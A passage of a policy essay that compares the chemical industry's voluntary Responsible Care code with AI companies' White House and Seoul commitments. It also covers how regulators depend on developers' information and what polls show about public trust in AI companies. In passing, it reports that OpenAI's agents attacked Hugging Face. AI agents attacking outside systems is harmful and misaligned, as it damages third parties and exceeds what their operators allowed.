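An accident, not pollution, had frightened the industry in 1984. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same researchers examined accidents at 2,963 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list it among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. This is plausible, because a company whose factory explodes bears much of the loss itself, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work better where following it is already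 in a company's interest.

### The industry's reply and outside certification

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the early research and quoted Lenox calling the results "a black eye for the chemical industry". Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied that the association had "significantly changed" the programme that year, replacing the old codes with a modern management system and adding a security programme that outsiders would verify. He also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recently recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. In his quoted reply, Yosie defended the reformed programme but did not dispute the findings about the old one.

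The association had other reasons to change. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of the code went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had come to require more of it. Few outsiders recognised or supported the programme, and some were calling for independent oversight.

Certification by outside auditors became compulsory in 2005. Critics had long said that this was what the code lacked, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no detectable average effect on emissions. In an earlier conference paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained the method, which compares the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at similar plants outside the programme. In *The effects of third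 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

One possible explanation is that auditors checked whether companies had a system for managing pollution, rather than whether they polluted less. Another is that certification came without strong penalties.

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and resell, adopted a tougher code of their own. Nash reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later expelled nine more for refusing inspections. It could do this because the big manufacturers that supplied the distributors wanted proof of good practice before doing business with them. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies impose them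 on their trading partners, but has no data on whether the distributors became safer.

The best-known success is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies and little competition, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

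### One reputation for a whole industry

Companies join such codes because they share a reputation. An example with invented numbers shows why they may then neglect the codes. Suppose an industry has ten companies. Following the code costs a company 3, and each company that follows it improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 1 to every company. If all ten follow the code, each gains 10 and pays 3, which leaves 7. A company that quietly ignores the code while the other nine follow it gains 9 and pays nothing. But if all ten reason this way, no company gains anything. Neglect would be unprofitable only if a company expected a penalty of more than 2, and the chemical association imposed none.

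A very large company may follow the code anyway, because it is the first one the public thinks of when chemicals are mentioned. If its own good conduct is therefore worth 4 to it, the benefit exceeds the cost of 3. King and Lenox found that large and well-known firms were more likely to be members. Dirtier firms were too, perhaps because they had most to gain from looking like everyone else. Membership was therefore a poor signal of good conduct, and on its own was a reason to guess that a firm was slightly dirtier than others of its kind.

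Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether chemical companies shared a reputation. They measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations changed in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. The fall was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after it started.

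The benefit came when the accident happened at a member's plant, and it went to members and non-members alike. Barnett and King think communication explains this. Members gave plant tours, met local officials and released information quickly when something went wrong. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant told a trade magazine that he no longer had his earlier fears. The researchers did not measure how much any company communicated, so this remains a hypothesis. It fits Nash's account of interviews at 16 firms, where many managers said the whole purpose of the code was dealing with the community.

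Taken together with the pollution studies, this suggests that an industry can recover credibility without doing better at what it promised. Investors stopped marking down the whole industry's shares after each accident, although members were cutting pollution no faster than other firms. A more favourable reading is that the code did make plants safer and investors noticed. Share prices are also an indirect measure of trust, because they fall when investors expect new regulations or lawsuits and so partly reflect how investors think other people will react.

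AI developers probably share a reputation to some extent. After the Hugging Face incident, three state legislators asked all the leading developers to slow down, not just OpenAI. But nobody has measured this effect in AI as Barnett and King did in chemicals, and it may be weaker. Chemical makers mostly sold to other manufacturers, and the public hardly knew them apart. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and know it by name, and Anthropic has built much of its business on seeming more careful than its rivals. A developer that can earn its own reputation has more reason both to behave well and to point out its rivals' failures.

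### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. One aim was to increase public trust. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what the models could do. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, there were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and only the one on public reporting gave outsiders any way to check whether companies were keeping their word.

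In 2025, a group of researchers scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a point only if they could find public evidence. Two of them separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, compared with roughly 50% expected by guessing, and the whole group settled the rest. The scoring still left a good deal to interpretation, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise to work on "protecting children".

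| Commitment | Questions | Example of what earned a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 4 | Watermarks or similar labels | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | Publishing the results of safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Giving safety teams real authority | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | Sharing unpublished findings with government | 53% |
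| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3 | Using outside testers | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 3 | Supporting education and training | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 | Paying for reports of unsafe behaviour | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | A programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. On securing model weights, the researchers' headline figures give an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while their detailed table gives 23%, with 10 at zero. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but was evidently counted as zero in the headline. Either way, most companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers about how they protect their models from theft.

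The highest average is the least meaningful because the researchers gave half the companies full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. These companies did not make models that produce images or audio, so they had nothing to label. Each earned 4 of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points, this way.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what a company did. A company may have excellent security and say little about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that each security criterion was publicly met by at least one company. A company may also publish a good policy and not follow it. Meta earned the point on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers credited any constructive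 step, whatever else the company was doing.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and its agents attacked Hugging Face the following year. The score could still be accurate, because OpenAI had promised to test its models and report on them, and had never promised that they would not misbehave. However, the score did not measure how safe OpenAI was, just as a completed checklist in the chemical companies' self-assessments did not show that the air was cleaner.

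Companies have also judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers thought sharing had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, without saying whether they covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it, though they did not treat the page as proof.

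Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The pattern seems to be the opposite of that in the chemical industry, where members of the association were the dirtier firms. But these averages don't show whether joining the Forum changes a company's behaviour. Its six members are among the largest AI companies, with the most staff to write reports and the most public attention. Some also earned a point for membership itself, because the Forum counted as a place to share information about risks. Testing whether joining changes behaviour would require separating its effect from the reasons for joining, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to do for chemicals.

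### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This group was more international and included Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

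That last promise is stricter than anything in the White House commitments, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. A company can also change its framework. Anthropic did so when it dropped its promise to pause, and no other signatory or government had the power to stop it.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or clearly specify which capabilities would make the company stop development.

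These scores are much lower than those for the White House commitments mainly because the standard is higher. The earlier researchers asked whether there was public evidence of a constructive step, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether a company's framework would satisfy a demanding risk manager. Some of their criteria may suit AI badly, since engineers can use long experience to estimate how often a valve fails, and nobody has comparable records for advanced AI. The scores also predate the changes several companies made to their frameworks in 2026. Because the scores assess only documents, a company with a weak framework might still behave cautiously, and one with an excellent framework might abandon it when a rival gets ahead.

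### How far the comparison goes

Companies in both industries made joint promises when public concern was high, described good practice in general terms and reported on their own conduct. A company could get some credit for promises it did not fully keep. The studies of the chemical industry give good reason not to treat an AI developer's signature on a voluntary commitment as evidence that it will behave better than a developer that did not sign.

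Responsible Care's record in the chemical industry does not show that AI commitments have failed. The program had about 160 member firms in 1996, most of them unknown to the public, while a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Members of a small group can watch each other more easily, and each has more to lose if the joint effort collapses. In this respect AI is more like nuclear power. But nuclear operators hardly competed with each other and answered to a strong regulator, whereas AI developers compete fiercely and face no federal regulator with similar powers.

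The harms also differ in how often they occur. Factories release chemicals every year, so a researcher can see a trend within a decade. The worst AI risks are rare or unprecedented events, and a reckless developer could go years without causing one. King and Lenox likewise decided against judging chemical firms by their accidents, because accidents are too infrequent to reveal much about any one company.

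It would also be hard to find a comparison group. The chemical studies had one because many firms stayed out of the programme. Nearly every leading American developer made the White House commitments, most of them on the same day. If their conduct improved afterwards, nobody could tell whether the commitments caused it or whether the companies would have done the same things for their customers anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem when explaining why they studied chemicals and not another concentrated industry.

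The biggest difference is that chemical companies had to report their emissions to a register, using the same form and list of substances, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. The reports were imperfect, but they began before Responsible Care did, and the companies had not chosen what to include. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to run, which results to publish and what counts as an incident, although some new laws require a degree of disclosure. King and Lenox wrote that research like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. To repeat it for AI, researchers would need several years of comparable records on matters such as security breaches and failed safety tests, both from developers that had made the commitments and from those that had not.

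## How regulators use what companies tell them

Officials who want to know what an unreleased AI model can do usually have to ask the company that built it, because the company has the model, the results of its own tests and many of the people who understand them. Officials therefore can't ignore a developer just because they distrust it.

### Why officials depend on developers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, note that companies can give regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. But relying on companies for it risks regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A company that persuades officials to adopt a rule that serves the public interest has not captured them, and neither has a company whose lobbying fails.

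Information capture means gaining influence over regulators by controlling the volume or technical content of the information they receive. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described it in 2010, worried that well-funded companies could send an agency more technical material than anyone else could. A company can also gain this influence by withholding what it knows.

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, for example when a company's own safety policy becomes the starting point for a law. Advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and selective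 release or withholding of information in nine. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information.

A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, and said "it feels like you're just losing". This is a problem even if every figure the company gives is true, because the company chose which figures to discuss.

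The interviews show which channels experts noticed but don't measure how much each one changed policy. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out new competitors, the kind David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking.

### What companies put in writing

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Levin (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has treated considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty. Most comments are public, so researchers can examine at least part of what companies tell officials.

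In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information. They removed short comments, mass-produced letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model missed between 10 and 19% of the citations, depending on the type, in a check against about a hundred hand-labelled documents.

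The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of equal length. A 2 means twice as many citations as a business comment.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
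| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks differences from businesses that could easily be due to chance. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited more research than businesses did. Only civil society groups and trade associations clearly cited more legal sources, although Tran and colleagues say that universities and government bodies did too.

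Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Businesses did not overwhelm agencies with research that nobody else could match. However, the comparison leaves out much of what Wagner feared. It holds length constant, so it does not test whether companies gain influence by writing more. Businesses were also the largest group, with 709 comments, and trade associations often speak for them too. Rossi and Stack (2023) report that in federal rulemaking generally, comments from industry often dwarf the substantive ones from non-governmental organisations.

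A citation count is also a poor measure of what a developer knows. A university has to cite published work to show that a model can help with hacking, whereas the developer can describe its own tests. That description may be the most valuable evidence an agency receives, and the hardest for it to check. The business category includes every kind of company, so its average may be a poor guide to the few that train large models. The researchers also removed supplementary attachments, so they did not count the sources in any technical report a company appended.

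Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, so Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

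Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence businesses cite in their comments. This would be inconsistent if the same companies had done both. But Tran and colleagues do not match the calls to the comments, so they may be comparing one company's words with another's conduct.

### Whether comments change rules

Counting citations cannot show whether officials believed a comment or acted on it. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to measure. They cite a 2024 survey by Topazian and others, in which 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators are similar, even officials who dislike a developer will probably consider the test results it shares.

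Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies publish an explanation with each rule, in which they cite comments they received. About two-thirds of these citations came with no responsive change to the rule. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. Companies may be preparing for court too. According to Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, organised interests submit massive comments that seem designed for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit.

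Other studies have measured responsiveness differently. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a change of substance. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared requests from mass campaigns with the Environmental Protection Agency's changes to its rules on five points, such as which substances a rule covered. The requests matched the changes on all five points in 19% of comments and on none in 54%. Even when all five matched, the agency might have made the changes anyway.

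None of these figures is for companies alone. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on federal rules, but later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that it did. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule businesses like is not necessarily evidence of regulatory capture, because officials may have had their own good reasons for adopting it.

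*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, responded to comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022. The agency responded more to better comments, but no more to powerful members, such as committee chairs, than to others. If agencies treat companies the same way, a developer's reputation should matter mainly when its argument relies on tests that officials cannot repeat.

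### What senators heard

Members of Congress rarely have time to check citations, and much of what they learn comes from witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman proposed a licensing agency at the first of these hearings.

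The technology industry was the largest group among the 21 hearing witnesses Leach lists. She assigns eight to the industry alone, among them Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five had partial or former ties to the industry, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The other eight were academics, media representatives and a state official. This list does not match her statement that participants overwhelmingly represented the industry, or her statement elsewhere that it supplied ten of sixteen.

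To find out which ideas the participants shared, Leach marked passages of about three lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on the understandings of AI that recurred. She identified three that industry witnesses often expressed and senators accepted:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead it, because their technology carries American values.

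Leach's best evidence of influence is that senators sometimes repeated a claim without its qualifications. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had asked for one. Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable.

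The direction of influence is less clear than she suggests. To show that senators took up the idea of inevitability, she quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Academics also encouraged high expectations. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Senators may have believed such claims because people with different interests agreed on them, or they may have believed them already.

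Leach used examples rather than counts and looked for shared beliefs, so disagreements get less space in her study. The study still makes it hard to argue that senators had stopped listening to developers by 2024. It does not show whether they listened less after a company reversed itself.

### Safety tests as an argument against rules

Developers can use their technical knowledge to influence whether governments adopt binding rules at all. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies describe safety tests. In their voluntary safety frameworks, developers present the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when governments propose laws, developers call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI said so in a 2023 submission to the US government and urged it to help the field mature. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity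 of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge describe a loop in which AI companies say the public can rely on voluntary frameworks because the tests are rigorous. The companies also call the tests immature and argue that governments should therefore fund research and delay strict laws. That research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a related complaint, that the government accepted the industry's expertise on safety but much of the industry then fought SB 1047.

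The two claims about testing can both be true, because a test might be good enough for a company's policy but not for a statute. A company can revise its own threshold in a week, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad one. But the test results are equally uncertain in both cases, so a developer that tells legislators the tests are immature should say so just as clearly when it uses a good result to reassure the public.

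Yew and Judge document what companies said, not how officials responded, and they do not argue that safety tests fail. One of their examples comes closer to showing an effect. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final act contains an exemption for it. This is consistent with Google having influenced the act, but Carpenter's warning applies here too.

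### Whether officials discount a company that contradicts itself

No published study appears to show that officials gave a company's evidence less weight because the company had contradicted itself. Existing research covers what officials value in a comment, how often comments change rules and which channels companies use, but it does not compare a company's influence before and after an inconsistency.

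The closest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts. Citing press reports, they say that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Officials who met these companies could have noticed the difference. Some of the experts were suspicious, and a former congressional staffer thought large companies might support regulation to write their existing practices into law and impose the cost on competitors. That is a reason to doubt a company's motives even if its position has always been consistent.

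An older debate about company-funded research also concerned motive. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* (2007) discusses the view that regulators should treat research differently if a regulated company paid for it, and replies that scientists with other funders have biases too. Neither argument depends on whether the company had changed its position.

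Tobacco is the clearest case of governments formally distrusting an industry. An international treaty requires its members to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* argues that the industry should be kept out of public consultations because of its conflicts of interest and past conduct. It recommends that companies be required to cite sources until then, so that officials can check their claims and see which research the industry funded. But tobacco companies misled the public about a deadly product for decades, so the way governments treat them is a poor guide to how officials will respond when an AI developer breaks a promise about open models.

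Researchers could look for a smaller effect in AI by comparing how often agencies adopted companies' suggestions before and after those companies publicly reversed a position, using companies that had not reversed as a control. They would need many reversals and would miss whatever officials said in private. They might also find no change for companies whose credibility had fallen, because an official who stops believing a company may still need its information and may demand documents instead of assurances.

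### Rules that rely less on a company's word

Several recent measures let officials make such demands. The table gives the main ones and their status in December 2026.

| Measure | What officials can check | What still depends on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a developer has published a safety framework and a report on each new model | What the framework promises, and the accuracy of most results | In force since January 2026 |
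| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed safety reports, internal documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Most of the testing | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; signing the code is optional |
| US government testing before release | How a model performs in the government's own tests | Whether to submit the model | Voluntary |
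| Whistleblower protection | A company's account against that of its staff | Whether anyone inside comes forward | In force in California, and in the EU for breaches of the AI Act |

SB 53 deals most directly with broken promises. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that secretly ignored its framework would be breaking the law, while ignoring a voluntary commitment would only risk embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 could have punished Anthropic if it had secretly abandoned its promise to pause, but the law does not stop a company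 from dropping such a promise openly, as Anthropic did.

California and New York also require developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An official can compare such a report with what the victims, the company's staff or outside researchers say. If nobody outside the company knows about an incident, the official depends on the company to admit it. Under California's SB 53, large developers must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. The public would otherwise rarely hear about these risks.

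The European Union gives officials the most power to investigate models themselves. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. The code of practice sets more detailed requirements for companies that sign it, including, in many cases, outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Developers of those models must also report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these reports can alert regulators to dangerous models they would otherwise not know about, but that the duty "fully hinges" on what counts as a serious incident. A narrow definition would let a company stay silent about a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

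Outside testing can replace a company's own claims only if the testers have enough access and can report what they find. In the United States, developers can choose to submit models to the federal government up to 30 days before release, according to Techdirt, which cites Axios. The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating the models. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI Security Institute often does not disclose its results, or whether companies acted on them. Such testing can inform officials, but everyone else learns little more than that a test took place.

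Whistleblowers can reveal what tests and reports miss, such as a manager telling staff to ignore a warning. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff for reporting a major danger or a violation of the act, but this protection covers only those who work on serious safety risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Even protected staff who report a colleague's misconduct may find it hard to get another job in a small industry.

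The legislators behind these laws mostly gave reasons other than broken promises, and those reasons would apply even to a company that had never contradicted itself. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's act, was concerned that companies might break their promises later, and argued that a legal duty would remove the commercial temptation to abandon a safety plan. European lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before developers had made their promises in Seoul.

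Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new rules make regulators more dependent on companies, because agencies without enough expertise turn to the dominant companies for guidance, and those companies then shape the rules. Dickinson would rather let courts apply general laws on fraud, negligence and contract. Courts have an advantage here because a judge can order a company to hand over internal records and have its executives questioned under oath. But a lawsuit usually begins after somebody has been harmed, so it is a poor way to find out whether an unreleased model is safe.

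## What surveys show about public trust

Officials need information from AI developers even if they distrust them, but the public can stop listening. Most Americans say they do not trust companies with AI. But pollsters have asked about several kinds of trust, and few of their questions concern AI developers' honesty.

### Businesses, developers and products

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked American adults each year, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) reports that 21% answered "some" or "a lot" in May 2023, 23% a year later and 31% in May 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the figure then fell to 27%. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applicants or a shop with a chatbot, so the answers are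 weak evidence of how much people trust the companies that train large models.

Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In February 2026, 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024. Because the question combines developing and using AI, the answers don't separate trust in a company that builds models, such as Google, from trust in one that uses them, such as an insurer. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

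In June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) published a survey, with fieldwork by YouGov, in which only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution on the list, below the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%). Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, but the survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in AI, which suits Anthropic's policy proposals. The 15% figure measures whether people want AI companies to have power, which is different from whether they believe what the companies say.

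*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses data from Morning Consult, a polling company that asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI itself. The table compares the answers.

| Survey | Dates and sample | What people judged | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley University and Gallup | 5–12 May 2025, 3,007 adults | Businesses that use AI | 31% | 69% |
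| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | US companies that develop and use AI | 33% | 59% |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | 15% | Not published |
| Laughlin | March and April 2026, 700 to 5,000 adults a month for each brand | OpenAI | 32% | 23% |
| Laughlin | As above | Anthropic | 17% | 9% |
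| YouGov | 13–16 February 2026 | AI itself | 35% | 58% |

More people trust OpenAI and Anthropic than distrust them. But in a separate Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, the share who trusted AI companies in general to use AI responsibly was 14 percentage points smaller than the share who did not. Individual companies may do better because many of the people who have an opinion of them probably use their products.

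People also seem to trust a product more than its maker. In the United States, net trust (the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it) was 18 points for ChatGPT and 9 for OpenAI. Part of the gap may exist because more people have heard of ChatGPT and so have an opinion of it. People can also use a product without trusting the industry behind it. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while confidence in companies hardly changed.

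### Trust in other countries

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across those countries, 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, compared with 50% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. The list of countries changes from year to year, so these small differences mean little. Like the Gallup question, the Ipsos question covers every company that uses AI.

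Americans stand out more for distrusting their government. Only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries, compared with 54% overall and 81% in Singapore. But Pew asked a similar question that same spring and found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. This 13-point difference is larger than the whole rise in Gallup's series, so a change over time is meaningful only if the pollster kept the same question.

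Laughlin's figures for ChatGPT, which all come from the same question, vary widely by country. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. The United States ranked 21st of 28 countries.

### Whether the reversals caused the distrust

Americans distrusted technology companies before most of the reversals. The advocacy group Public Citizen lists a 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Gallup finished its 2023 survey on 15 May, the day before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. No other survey in the series has found lower trust.

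Over the next two years, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and accused DeepSeek of distillation while defending its own copying. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by ten points over the same period. Altman's statement to senators that government approval would be "disastrous" came on the fourth day of Gallup's 2025 survey, too late to affect many of the answers.

The fall in 2026 fits the theory better. In the preceding year, Meta had become more cautious about open models, and Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and dropped its promise to pause. But if Gallup's 2026 sample was about as large as its 2025 one, a four-point fall is only just larger than chance would produce. Pew's figure did not change between 2024 and 2026, although Pew finished its 2026 survey the day before Anthropic dropped its promise.

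The rise in trust does not prove that the reversals were harmless, because trust might have risen further without them. A national survey could also miss damage. As a hypothetical example, if one adult in ten heard about a reversal and a fifth of those people stopped trusting AI companies, overall trust would fall by two percentage points, which is less than the margin of error in Gallup's 2025 survey.

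People who have never heard of an AI company cannot think less of it for changing its position. When Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of, 90% chose ChatGPT but only 51% chose Claude. Laughlin reports that 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic and 44% had no opinion of OpenAI.

The international figures are another reason for doubt. In the 15 countries Laughlin covers, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia between April 2025 and April 2026 and rose in the other 12, including Britain. OpenAI's record was the same in all of them. Americans hear more about the company's dealings with Congress, so its reversals could have damaged trust more in the United States, but that would not explain why trust fell most in Australia.

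### Jobs, politics and business in general

Fear of losing work is a more obvious explanation. It was the most common worry about AI in every state in Anthropic's survey, and 64% of Americans shared it. In Gallup's surveys, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs fell from 75% in 2023 to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. Trust moved in the opposite direction both times. The changes between 2025 and 2026 were especially large among 18- to 29-year-olds. The share who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who trusted businesses with AI fell from 30% to 20%.

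These changes do not prove that one caused the other, and a two-point fall in worry about jobs can hardly explain a ten-point rise in trust. In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at the university, suggests that trust rose because the technology had improved and more people had used it. That is plausible for 2025, but AI use kept rising in 2026 while trust fell.

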